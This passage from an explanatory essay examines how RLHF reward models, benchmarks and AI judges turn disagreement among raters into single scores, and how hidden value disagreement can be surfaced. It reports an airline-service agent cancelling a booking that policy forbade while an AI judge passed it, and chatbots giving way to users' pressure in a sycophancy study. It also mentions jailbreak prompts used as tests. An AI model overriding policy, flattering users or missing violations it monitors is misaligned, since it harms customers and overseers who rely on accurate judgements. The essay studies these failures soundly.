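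Their agreement depended on that aim. An insurer that wanted to cut its spending by finding its most expensive patients could have concluded from the same results that the model worked. And with a better measure of need, a hospital would still have to decide what to do if the sickest patients were not the ones the programme could help most.

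## How AI training and testing turn disagreement into one score

Anyone can look up the formula for a climate total and find the hundred-year horizon in it. Developers of AI chatbots have no such formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare answers, fit a score to the comparisons, and train the chatbot to give answers that score higher. When people disagree, the fitting method determines whose preferences count for more, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

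### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. Raters see two answers to a question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before.

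Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a way of ranking competitors from the results of their matches. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. Because the same scores apply to all raters, the model treats disagreement between them as chance.

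Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters really want different things, the scores fitted by this procedure rank answers by their Borda count. The term comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all its rivals. The theorem assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

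To see why it holds, suppose an answer wins 70% of its comparisons but its present score implies that it should win only 60%. A higher score would make the raters' choices more probable, so the fit can still improve. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, then for every answer $a$

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

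The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so ranking answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) credits the link with Borda to Anderson and colleagues (2009). Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this link to what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as a rater's income or the instructions the rater was following.

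### The students who need aid

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 80% of users slightly prefer other content, which is worth 1 more to them than the aid information. The other 20% need the aid information, which is worth 10 more to them. On average, the aid answer is better by

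$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

But raters report only which answer they prefer. The other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and the gap in scores that predicts this is

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The reward model therefore ranks the aid answer lower. Even if the information were worth 1,000 to the students who need it, the gap in scores would still be ln 4.

Training can then make the minority's answer much rarer than the minority. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of training as

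$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{\beta r}$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the chatbot mentioned the grant in half of its answers before training. Afterwards it would do so in 20% of them if $\beta$ is 1, but in only about 1.5% if $\beta$ is 3.

These students may not disagree about values. Each was only saying what was useful to them, and they might all agree that someone who can't afford college should hear about grants. A developer could solve much of the problem by having the chatbot ask about money first. The student's reply would then be part of the conversation that the reward model scores, so the same answer could score high for one student and low for another.

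Knowing more about the user doesn't always resolve disagreement between raters. In one dataset, a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refused, and the other took up the idea enthusiastically. Raters who disagree about which answer is better may be disagreeing about what a chatbot should do for any user.

### What pooled choices cannot show

The 80% figure is compatible with very different populations:

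| Population | How other content wins 80% of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Two lasting camps | 80% of users always choose it and 20% never do |
| One like-minded but noisy group | It is worth ln 4 more to every user, and each chooses it 80% of the time |
| Some users with no preference | 60% always choose it, and 40% don't mind and choose at random |

The Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of ln 4 to all three populations. In the noisy group, the chatbot should favour other content, because the choices against that content are slips. With two camps and the numbers above, it should favour the aid answer if it can give only one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no amount of anonymous forced-choice data can distinguish such populations, though asking the same people twice can reveal lasting camps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025)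 contains a related proof that, without information about who gave each label, no method in a broad class of statistical methods can reliably estimate how much preferences vary.

Pooling does less harm when raters' departures from the average behave like independent random noise of the same kind for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by average utility. The student-aid example does not meet this condition because users differ much more about the aid answer. In general, no method that uses only comparisons is guaranteed to recover the order of average utilities.

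Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility users can lose when training combines their conflicting preferences into one score. They describe RLHF as fitting the preferences of a "mythical" user and then serving that user instead of the real ones. In their model, each real user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, where $k$ sets how strongly differences in value affect choices. At a $k$ of 10, a user who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it about 73% of the time. If each user makes a single comparison, any method has a worst case in which the best possible average utility is at least about $k/2$ times what users get, which is five times at a $k$ of 10. For large $k$, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as that, and it can be far worse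 when training penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. These results describe the worst possible populations of users under the model, so they don't predict what happens to ordinary users.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the effect of pooling in real data. The AI company Anthropic had asked raters to compare some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and released both sets together. The researchers trained one reward model on each set and a third on both. They tested whether each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick chatbots.

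| Comparisons used in training | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was almost as good as the first at judging helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The conflict came from the instructions, so it could arise without anyone holding unusual values. A developer who had kept track of the two sets could have decided openly how much harm to accept for a given gain in helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose distributional preference learning, a method that gives each answer a range of scores.

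Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. In a sample of these disagreements, the most common reason was length, which played a part in 38% and 44% of cases in the two datasets. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed.

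Much of this disagreement is about taste. A preference for short answers is hardly a moral position, but a chatbot that always writes long answers will still annoy people who prefer short ones. Some of the disagreement also comes from raters whose own judgments are unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the typical rater judges similar questions inconsistently, so a dataset can contain both noise and lasting differences between raters.

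### How the method of pooling changes the winner

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. With only these two answers, A gets the higher score. A developer then adds C, a slightly clumsier version of B that every rater ranks just below B.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
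| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is a practical problem for chatbots, which tend to produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

Many developers replace the raters' separate choices with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. In this example, A would then beat both B and C and come first. This step changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals each beats by a majority. A developer might regard it as merely cleaning up the data.

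A's supporters could also restore A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A ahead on 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda's rule gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport, although raters would need some idea of how others were voting to do it effectively.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) argues that developers should choose the voting rule openly. They make that choice through the loss function, the formula that penalises a reward model for wrong predictions, and the paper matches several loss functions to the voting rules they imitate. No voting rule is neutral. Borda's rule, for example, tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and critics complain that its results are bland.

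A reward model can even go against raters who all agree. This can't happen if every answer gets its own independent score. But real reward models calculate scores from features that answers share, so a change that improves one score also moves others. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a small example with a single rater. In everyday terms, suppose that the model scores answers only on accuracy and length, and that the rater likes both but gives accuracy twice the weight. The rater sees these three answers:

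| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Rater's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Much longer than the second | Same as the second | 1 |
| Second | – | – | 3 |
| Third | Very slightly shorter than the second | Very slightly more accurate than the second | 2 |

If the model has a limited total weight to divide between the features, it fits the rater's choices best by putting almost all of that weight on length, because length predicts both of the first answer's wins with confidence. As a result, the model ranks the second answer above the third, although the rater did not.

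Disagreements among several raters about some answers can limit the weights in a similar way, and the model may then misrank a pair on which all the raters agree. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can still happen with more flexible reward models, including simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also show that, for simple linear models under idealised conditions, a suitably even spread of comparisons makes the model follow the raters wherever they all agree. Large groups of people seldom agree completely, so the result matters most when a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, take the place of raters. An answer could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

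Methods that avoid a separate reward model still have to pool preferences. Holliday and colleagues show that one of them, direct preference optimisation, which researchers often associate with Borda's rule, can fail two tests that a standard probabilistic version of Borda passes. Both tests concern how the result changes when voters join. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a chatbot to do well in comparisons against its strongest rival. In the analysis by Gölz and colleagues, no method can have a better worst case. Yet Holliday and colleagues find that when the penalty for drifting is too weak, greater support for an answer can make the chatbot less likely to give it.

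### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice always produces a winner, even when the rater would have accepted either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let raters accept as many answers as they liked. They recruited Malaysians of different ages and ethnic backgrounds, and based their questions on Malaysian online discussions of subjects such as religion, language and work. The final data covered 20 participants and 107 questions, each with three AI-written answers. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not.

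On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers each had majority support from the raters. A method that kept only the top answer would have discarded at least one of them. On 41% of the questions, there was no single top answer. The answers in the third position came first on only 14 questions but had majority support on 73.

The 79% figure is close to what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure therefore mostly reflects how readily participants accepted answers, and it can't show that they had different ideas of a good answer.

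The raters' written reasons are better evidence. One question was about using Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted an answer with practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business custom. A chatbot that gave only the practical answer would have lost some variety, but all three raters would still have found its answer acceptable.

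Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnosis, not an estimate for Malaysia as a whole, and they did not train a reward model. A real reward model would normally score a close runner-up almost as high as the winner, so the runner-up would disappear only if training optimized strongly enough for the score. The study does support a narrower criticism of forced choices. In 70% of the judgements, a rater accepted more than one answer, and a forced choice would have recorded a preference for just one.

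### Tests that share a name

Developers also use single scores to compare finished systems. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, asks users to choose between two chatbots' answers and fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that this effectively ranks chatbots by Borda count, so a chatbot's rank can depend on which other chatbots are on the list.

Most other tests are benchmarks, which combine a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition. The paper's example of a contested term is "harmlessness".

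Bean and colleagues use "contested" more broadly than Gallie did. They apply it to anything with many possible definitions or no clear one, which includes terms that are merely vague. Their review also relied on judgement, and when two reviewers coded the same papers, they agreed only moderately across the review's questions. Still, people who dispute what harmlessness is could all cite the same score, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

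Benchmarks also use the word "safety" for different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and their scoring formulas. Three of them report a "safety score". One checks that a system doesn't reveal forbidden information, another gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for particular users, and a third measures medical safety with unequal weights. Some benchmarks reward a system for refusing harmful requests, while others penalise it for refusing harmless ones, so a chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly on the first kind and fail the second.

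When such measures are combined into one score, the choice of weights can decide which model ranks first. Suppose chatbot X refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while chatbot Y refuses 75% and answers 80%. With equal weights, Y wins by 77.5 to 75. If refusing harmful requests counts double, X wins by 80 to about 77. A hospital and a novelist could reasonably want different weights, but a league table shows them the same winner. Solanke did not count how often benchmarks use one label for different things, so the catalogue shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

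Once enough people use a benchmark, its definition of what it measures can become the standard one. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of RealToxicityPrompts, which uses an automatic tool to classify text as toxic. They argue that its results have become an accepted standard for toxicity despite known biases. They also point out that users can want different things from one score. A software engineer may want a mathematics score to predict a model's accuracy in a product, while a cognitive scientist may want it to show how the model's abilities compare with a person's.

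Evaluators can also disagree about a single piece of work. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied AI agents that handled customers' requests for an imaginary airline and shop in 2,160 conversations. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database with the correct one, while a separate AI system judged each conversation as a pass or a fail. The AI judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the conversations, but matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. A score can therefore be very consistent and still measure something different from what the benchmark measures.

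In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the AI judge passed it. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes like this in a sample of 120 conversations, and the AI judge passed all 11. A more capable AI judge passed six. These verdicts were mistakes rather than a different view of good service, because the airline's policy was clear.

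The human annotators had more trouble agreeing about policy in general. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. At first they agreed about the request in 84% of conversations but about the policy in only 65%. They then decided to judge policy by the final result and ignore missteps that the agent had corrected, which raised their agreement to 74%. A company that cares about every breach of procedure would count those missteps too, and its score would also be called "policy compliance".

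### The case for a single score

A chatbot has to give some answer to each question, and training it requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones. A single score does this easily for millions of answers that no person has read. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the standard method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. If most differences between raters are momentary slips, pooling their choices is the sensible way to cancel them out. The evidence that raters are inconsistent strengthens this argument.

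Giving more weight to people who care more is also risky. In the student-aid example, average utility protects a minority with a serious need. But if 1% of raters claimed that an answer was worth 200 more units of utility to them, they would outweigh the other 99%, who preferred a different answer by 1 unit. Some of the 1% might be exaggerating, and others might sincerely want something terrible. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting each choice equally doesn't account for how much people care, but it limits how much anyone can gain by overstating it.

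The alternatives to a single score have drawbacks too. A developer could train a separate reward model for each group of users, but would have to define the groups and decide which model to use for a new user. Adapting a chatbot to each person avoids these decisions, but Halpern and colleagues note that it may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. For benchmarks, Bean and colleagues think combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate, but they also recommend measuring the components separately. Readers can then weight the components differently without rerunning the tests.

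These arguments are strongest where people want the same thing or where the conversation reveals what each of them needs. They are weaker for a request like the one about the video game. More raters would let the developer estimate more exactly how many people want the chatbot to refuse, but the developer would still have to decide what share is enough.

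## Ways to find a hidden disagreement

Someone has to notice a disagreement about values before a developer or a school board can decide how to handle it. Several methods can reveal one even when every board member voted for the same score, though some also pick up differences unrelated to values.

### Writing down the conception first

The most direct method is to ask people what they mean by a term before anyone measures it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from the social sciences. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including which observable signs count and how they combine. The instrument is the procedure for getting numbers, such as instructions to raters and a scoring rule, and the measurements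 are the resulting numbers.

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves the raters to supply the definition. In their example, the workers who helped build two popular tests for stereotypes in language models may have had contradictory ideas about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic collected the harmlessness data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used in their experiment. Anthropic asked workers to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot and then pick the more harmful of two answers. It left "harmful" undefined to get more varied data. One worker asked the chatbot what it would write in alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes.

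Chehbouni and colleagues sorted about 4,200 of the answers that workers had preferred as less harmful. In 11.8% of them, the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but the alternative was worse. Three possible definitions of a harmless answer therefore give very different results:

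| Systematised concept of a harmless answer | Share of preferred answers that qualify |
|---|---|
| Less harmful than the alternative | 100% |
| Contains nothing harmful | 56.3% |
| Refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |

Two developers could both train on this data "for harmlessness" without learning that they defined it differently. If they had to choose a row, they would find out. People who can't read the code could also join the argument. Wallach and colleagues imagine someone objecting that the list of signs used to measure demeaning text leaves out calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

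A definition of a contested term can contain another contested term. One definition that Wallach and colleagues discuss mentions threats to people's "sense of security or dignity", and people who accept it may have different ideas of dignity. Wallach and colleagues recommend then listing specific signs, such as comparing a group to animals. This exposes more disagreement, but only among people willing to argue about the list. Others may accept it as a compromise, or because they haven't thought about the cases it leaves out.

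### Cases that pull the conceptions apart

Test cases can reveal differences that people have never put into words, but only if the rival conceptions imply different verdicts on them. Oktar and colleagues point out that astronomers saw the stars stay the same size all year, and that both those who put the Earth at the centre and those who put the sun there took this as support. The first group could say that the stars were always equally far away, and the second that they were too distant for the Earth's movement to make a visible difference. More observations of that kind could not have settled the dispute.

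To construct useful cases for the school board, list the conceptions that its members might hold and give each one a different winner. Suppose that "better reading" might mean higher average attainment, more help for the weakest readers, or a greater love of books. The board could consider three imaginary programmes that cost the same and take the same amount of teachers' time:

| Programme | Average gain in score | Gain among the weakest readers | Change in books each child reads for pleasure |
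|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 2 | +1 |
| F | 6 | 8 | +1 |
| G | 6 | 2 | +5 |

Each member should choose privately, before any discussion, and treat the figures as certain. Someone who cares most about average attainment will choose E, someone who cares most about the weakest readers will choose F, and someone who cares most about a love of books will choose G. If everyone chooses E, the board can raise the last figure for G until people start to switch. A member who switches at 6 books values them much more than one who switches only at 20, even though both chose E at first.

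This method can't detect a value that nobody thought to include. A member who mainly wants parents to have more say would find no reason in the table to prefer any programme. Members may also look beyond the figures they are given. Someone may choose E because they expect high scores to produce keen readers later, and the board would mistake that prediction for a value.

Researchers have begun to automate the search for such cases. Oktar and colleagues describe statistical methods that generate the items that two people or systems represent most differently. So far, the methods do this only in simple domains such as recognising faces.

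### Asking why

Most of the evidence that people's reasons reveal hidden differences comes from a task in which they judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), people gave the same verdict but very different explanations on about 13% of the items. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that similar reasoning predicted the same verdict better than the same verdict predicted similar reasoning.

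A person's reasons can also change while their verdict stays the same. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), five people judged the same statements twice, once against a text and once against a picture. The researchers then compared each person's two explanations on 170 items, chosen because the pattern of disagreement had changed. Of the 391 cases where a person gave the same verdict both times and the researchers could compare the reasons, the reason had changed in 157 (40%). The rate would probably be lower on items not chosen this way.

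Participants in these studies were interpreting sentences, so the results don't show how often voters or board members have conflicting values. People's explanations of their values may also be less reliable. Oktar and colleagues note that people use their own judgements to work out what they prefer, so someone may come up with a reason only after making the choice it is supposed to explain.

A test case can check a stated reason. If a member says scores matter only because they lead children to love books, the board can ask that member to choose between E and G. A member who accepts the figures and still picks E must also care about something else.

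### Keeping the spread of judgements

A developer with a million comparisons can't interview every rater, but can look for signs of disagreement in the comparisons themselves by using distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023. This method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, to show how its value varies with hidden context, such as who the rater was.

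In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. To predict whether answer $a$ will beat answer $b$, the model imagines drawing a score from each curve and asks how often the first will be higher:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. Suppose $a$ has a mean of 2 and $b$ a mean of 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, $a$ should win more than 99% of the time. If the standard deviation for $a$ is 3 instead, $a$ should win only about 74% of the time. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to best fit the raters' choices. A divisive answer tends to lose fairly often to poor rivals and beat good ones fairly often, which a wide curve can fit. A second version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several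 evenly spaced scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without telling the model which instruction each rater had followed. They calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from hidden influences. In the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, it was 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.53 for harmlessness and 0.41 for the two combined. The method therefore detected that something was dividing the ratings, but it could not identify the two instructions.

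They then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. Instead of an answer's mean score, they took its 1st percentile, a score so low that only 1% of the range lies below it. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −2.7, against −0.2 for the safe answer. On the jailbreak prompts, the results were:

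| Reward model, trained on both kinds of data | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate scores, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Keeping the spread of scores made the model safer only once someone decided how to use it. With mean scores, both versions that kept the spread preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did.

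Caution is also a value judgement, because it gives the most weight to whoever dislikes an answer most. That seems right for jailbreaks, but it would not help the low-income students who need to hear about grants. In the earlier example, most users value the aid information one unit less than other content, so its 1st percentile is still one unit lower and the other content is preferred again.

Later methods describe the spread in more detail. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every rater's judgement and tested how well the models could distinguish pairs of answers that divided raters from pairs on which they agreed. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, their models scored 0.16 higher than standard ones. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several reward models at once, each meant to represent a part of the population, and adjusts the mixture to suit the user's request.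 *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows the distribution of an answer's scores to have several peaks, while a bell curve has only one. Multiple peaks were more common where human ratings were more divided.

However, a peak does not necessarily represent a group of people. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of this research up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that a component may predict choices well without matching any stable value or community. They suggest checking whether the component reappears in new samples of the data and asking people whether its label describes them.

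They also show how a perfect overall match can hide errors. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages will still predict the correct total of 50%.

### Noise, misreading, beliefs and values

Raters may disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that arises because a task draws on people's own beliefs and experiences. A researcher usually needs more than one anonymous answer from each rater to tell the two apart.

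Repeat ratings are the best check for momentary noise. Take the three populations from the last section in which one answer wins 80% of its comparisons. In all three, two raters chosen at random will disagree 32% of the time. But asking the same person twice, or letting people decline to choose, gives different results:

| Population | One rater gives different answers on two occasions | Declines to choose when allowed |
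|---|---|---|
| Two lasting camps | 0% | 0% |
| One like-minded but noisy group | 32% | 0% |
| 60% have a firm preference, 40% have none | 20% | 40% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove a general rule for this. Let $D_{\text{different}}$ be how often two different raters disagree, and $D_{\text{same}}$ how often one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. Then

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

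where $\tau$ measures lasting differences between raters. (It is the variance of their average answers when one choice counts as +1 and the other as −1.) The rule assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. In practice, people who remember what they said may repeat it, and their noise will then look like conviction.

Repeat ratings can also show that an apparent disagreement was never firm. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored 250 of the texts. Their first scores had correlated weakly with each other, but their second scores had a correlation of 0.678, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. An analyst who saw only the first round might have concluded that the two had incompatible ideas of subjectivity.

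Some raters may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a range from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers that reflect no preference. If many people decline to choose when they are allowed to, the developer should not treat the choices they make when forced as votes.

Raters who consistently disagree may have the same values but interpret the request differently. Zhang and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the disagreements they examined partly to unclear requests. In one example, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described itself as a server, while the other behaved like one and waited for a command. To check for differences in interpretation, researchers can ask raters what they think the user wanted, then clarify the request and ask them to choose again.

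Beliefs are harder to separate from values. Oktar and colleagues explain why showing everyone the same evidence can fail to separate them. If one person thinks a source usually tells the truth and another thinks it usually misleads, the same statement from it will shift their beliefs in opposite directions. Asking people to suppose that something is true often works better. The board members who disagree about whether fifth-grade gains last could each choose a programme assuming the gains last, and then choose again assuming they don't. If the members agree with each other both times, their dispute was about the facts.

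The researcher also needs to know which ratings came from the same person, though a code number is enough to identify them. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell whether people who reject one answer reject others for the same reason. If a disagreement remains after repeat ratings, a clearer question and shared assumptions about the facts, it is probably about values, though some other untested difference may explain it.

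### Several numbers side by side

An organisation can also make disagreement easier to see by publishing more than one metric. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that developers should keep conflicting metrics instead of picking one, because conflicting metrics represent more people's values and preserve more of what a concept like fairness means. It also argues that training on several goals stops a system from exploiting the weaknesses of one.

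The first two arguments fit the dispute over COMPAS. If a county had published both the reliability of its warnings and its false-alarm rates, the public would have seen what each side was complaining about. The third argument has less to do with values. Dai and Xiao's example is a vision system with two goals that nobody objects to, labelling scenes and judging depth. It became better at both when its training method managed conflicts between them.

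Dai and Xiao also go too far when they treat each metric as an exact statement of how somebody understands a concept. Two metrics may conflict because one is badly made. When the hospital software's cost predictions conflicted with measures of patients' health, the people involved did not need to keep both out of respect for different values.

The main objection is that someone still has to choose. A court can report three error rates, but it must set one cut-off. Dai and Xiao answer that conflicts often shrink if people accept small inequalities. They cite a study of 18 real datasets, which found that many models came close to meeting several fairness standards at once. They want researchers to work out how much inconsistency is acceptable.

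In the earlier example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 25%, equally reliable warnings and equal miss rates led to false-alarm rates of 40% and 13%. Suppose the court instead lets warnings be right 65% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second, and lets the score miss 45% of reoffenders in the first and 35% in the second. The false-alarm rates become about 30% and 18%, so the gap falls from 27 percentage points to 12. That might be a good compromise, but whoever sets the tolerances makes a value judgement about each inequality.

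A set of metrics can hide a disagreement too. Two board members may approve a report that lists test scores and books read, when one plans to look only at the scores and the other only at the books. The board would learn more by asking them beforehand what they would do if one measure rose and the other fell.

### Whether AI assistants should point it out

An AI assistant talks to one person at a time, so it can agree with two people who disagree with each other. Suppose one user wants to hear that fairness means equal treatment and another that it means equal results. If the assistant agrees with each of them, neither learns that the other view exists. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that assistants should therefore say when a view is one of several, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for a reason.

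The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 conversations and GPT-4o on 100. In each conversation, a user made a claim and asked for support, then pressed the point without new evidence or arguments. Human coders judged the replies.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved toward the user's view under pressure | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Marked a view as partial in the first reply | 24.7% | 18.5% |
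| Of changes of position, share coded as principled | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Of changes of position, share coded as giving in | 49.1% | 62.3% |

The first row is good evidence that these two older models often gave way when users insisted. The low share of principled changes is much weaker evidence. The coding rules counted a change as principled only if there was a new fact, argument or consideration, and the users were instructed to supply none, so a principled assistant would mostly have kept its position.

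The coders also had trouble with this judgement. In a pilot, their agreement about the reasons for a change was only 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Vishwarupe and colleagues tightened the rules, partly by telling coders to count unclear cases as giving in, and agreement rose to 0.74 for Claude. They write that the true share of principled changes may be lower than they report and the share of giving in higher, but counting unclear cases as giving in would inflate the reported share of giving in.

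Only a third of the conversations were about contested claims. In another third the user was broadly right, as when an employee planned to document work outside their job description. In the rest the user was broadly wrong, as when a parent claimed that vaccines cause autism. An assistant that gives in to that parent is failing to tell the truth, not hiding a disagreement about values. It also shouldn't present the claim as one reasonable view among several. The paper breaks down its overall scores by subject, such as health or finance, but not by type of claim, so those scores don't show how the models handled value disagreements.

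The study therefore supports a worry about flattery more than the wider argument about disagreement. Whether people are always better off when a disagreement comes into the open is a separate question. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn against training assistants to maximise their score, because a model could learn to add "some say X, others say Y" to everything. A more direct experiment would have an assistant talk with pairs of users who mean different things by the same word, then ask each user whether they had learned of the other meaning.

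## When leaving the disagreement unstated is reasonable

Bringing a disagreement into the open takes time and can start an unnecessary quarrel. A school board that must buy a reading programme by June may never agree on what reading is for. If all its members want programme C, making them settle that question first could leave the children without a programme.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known case for deciding without first resolving the disagreement. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls a decision like the board's an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a conclusion without agreeing on a theory that would justify it, or even having one.

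### Agreements without a theory

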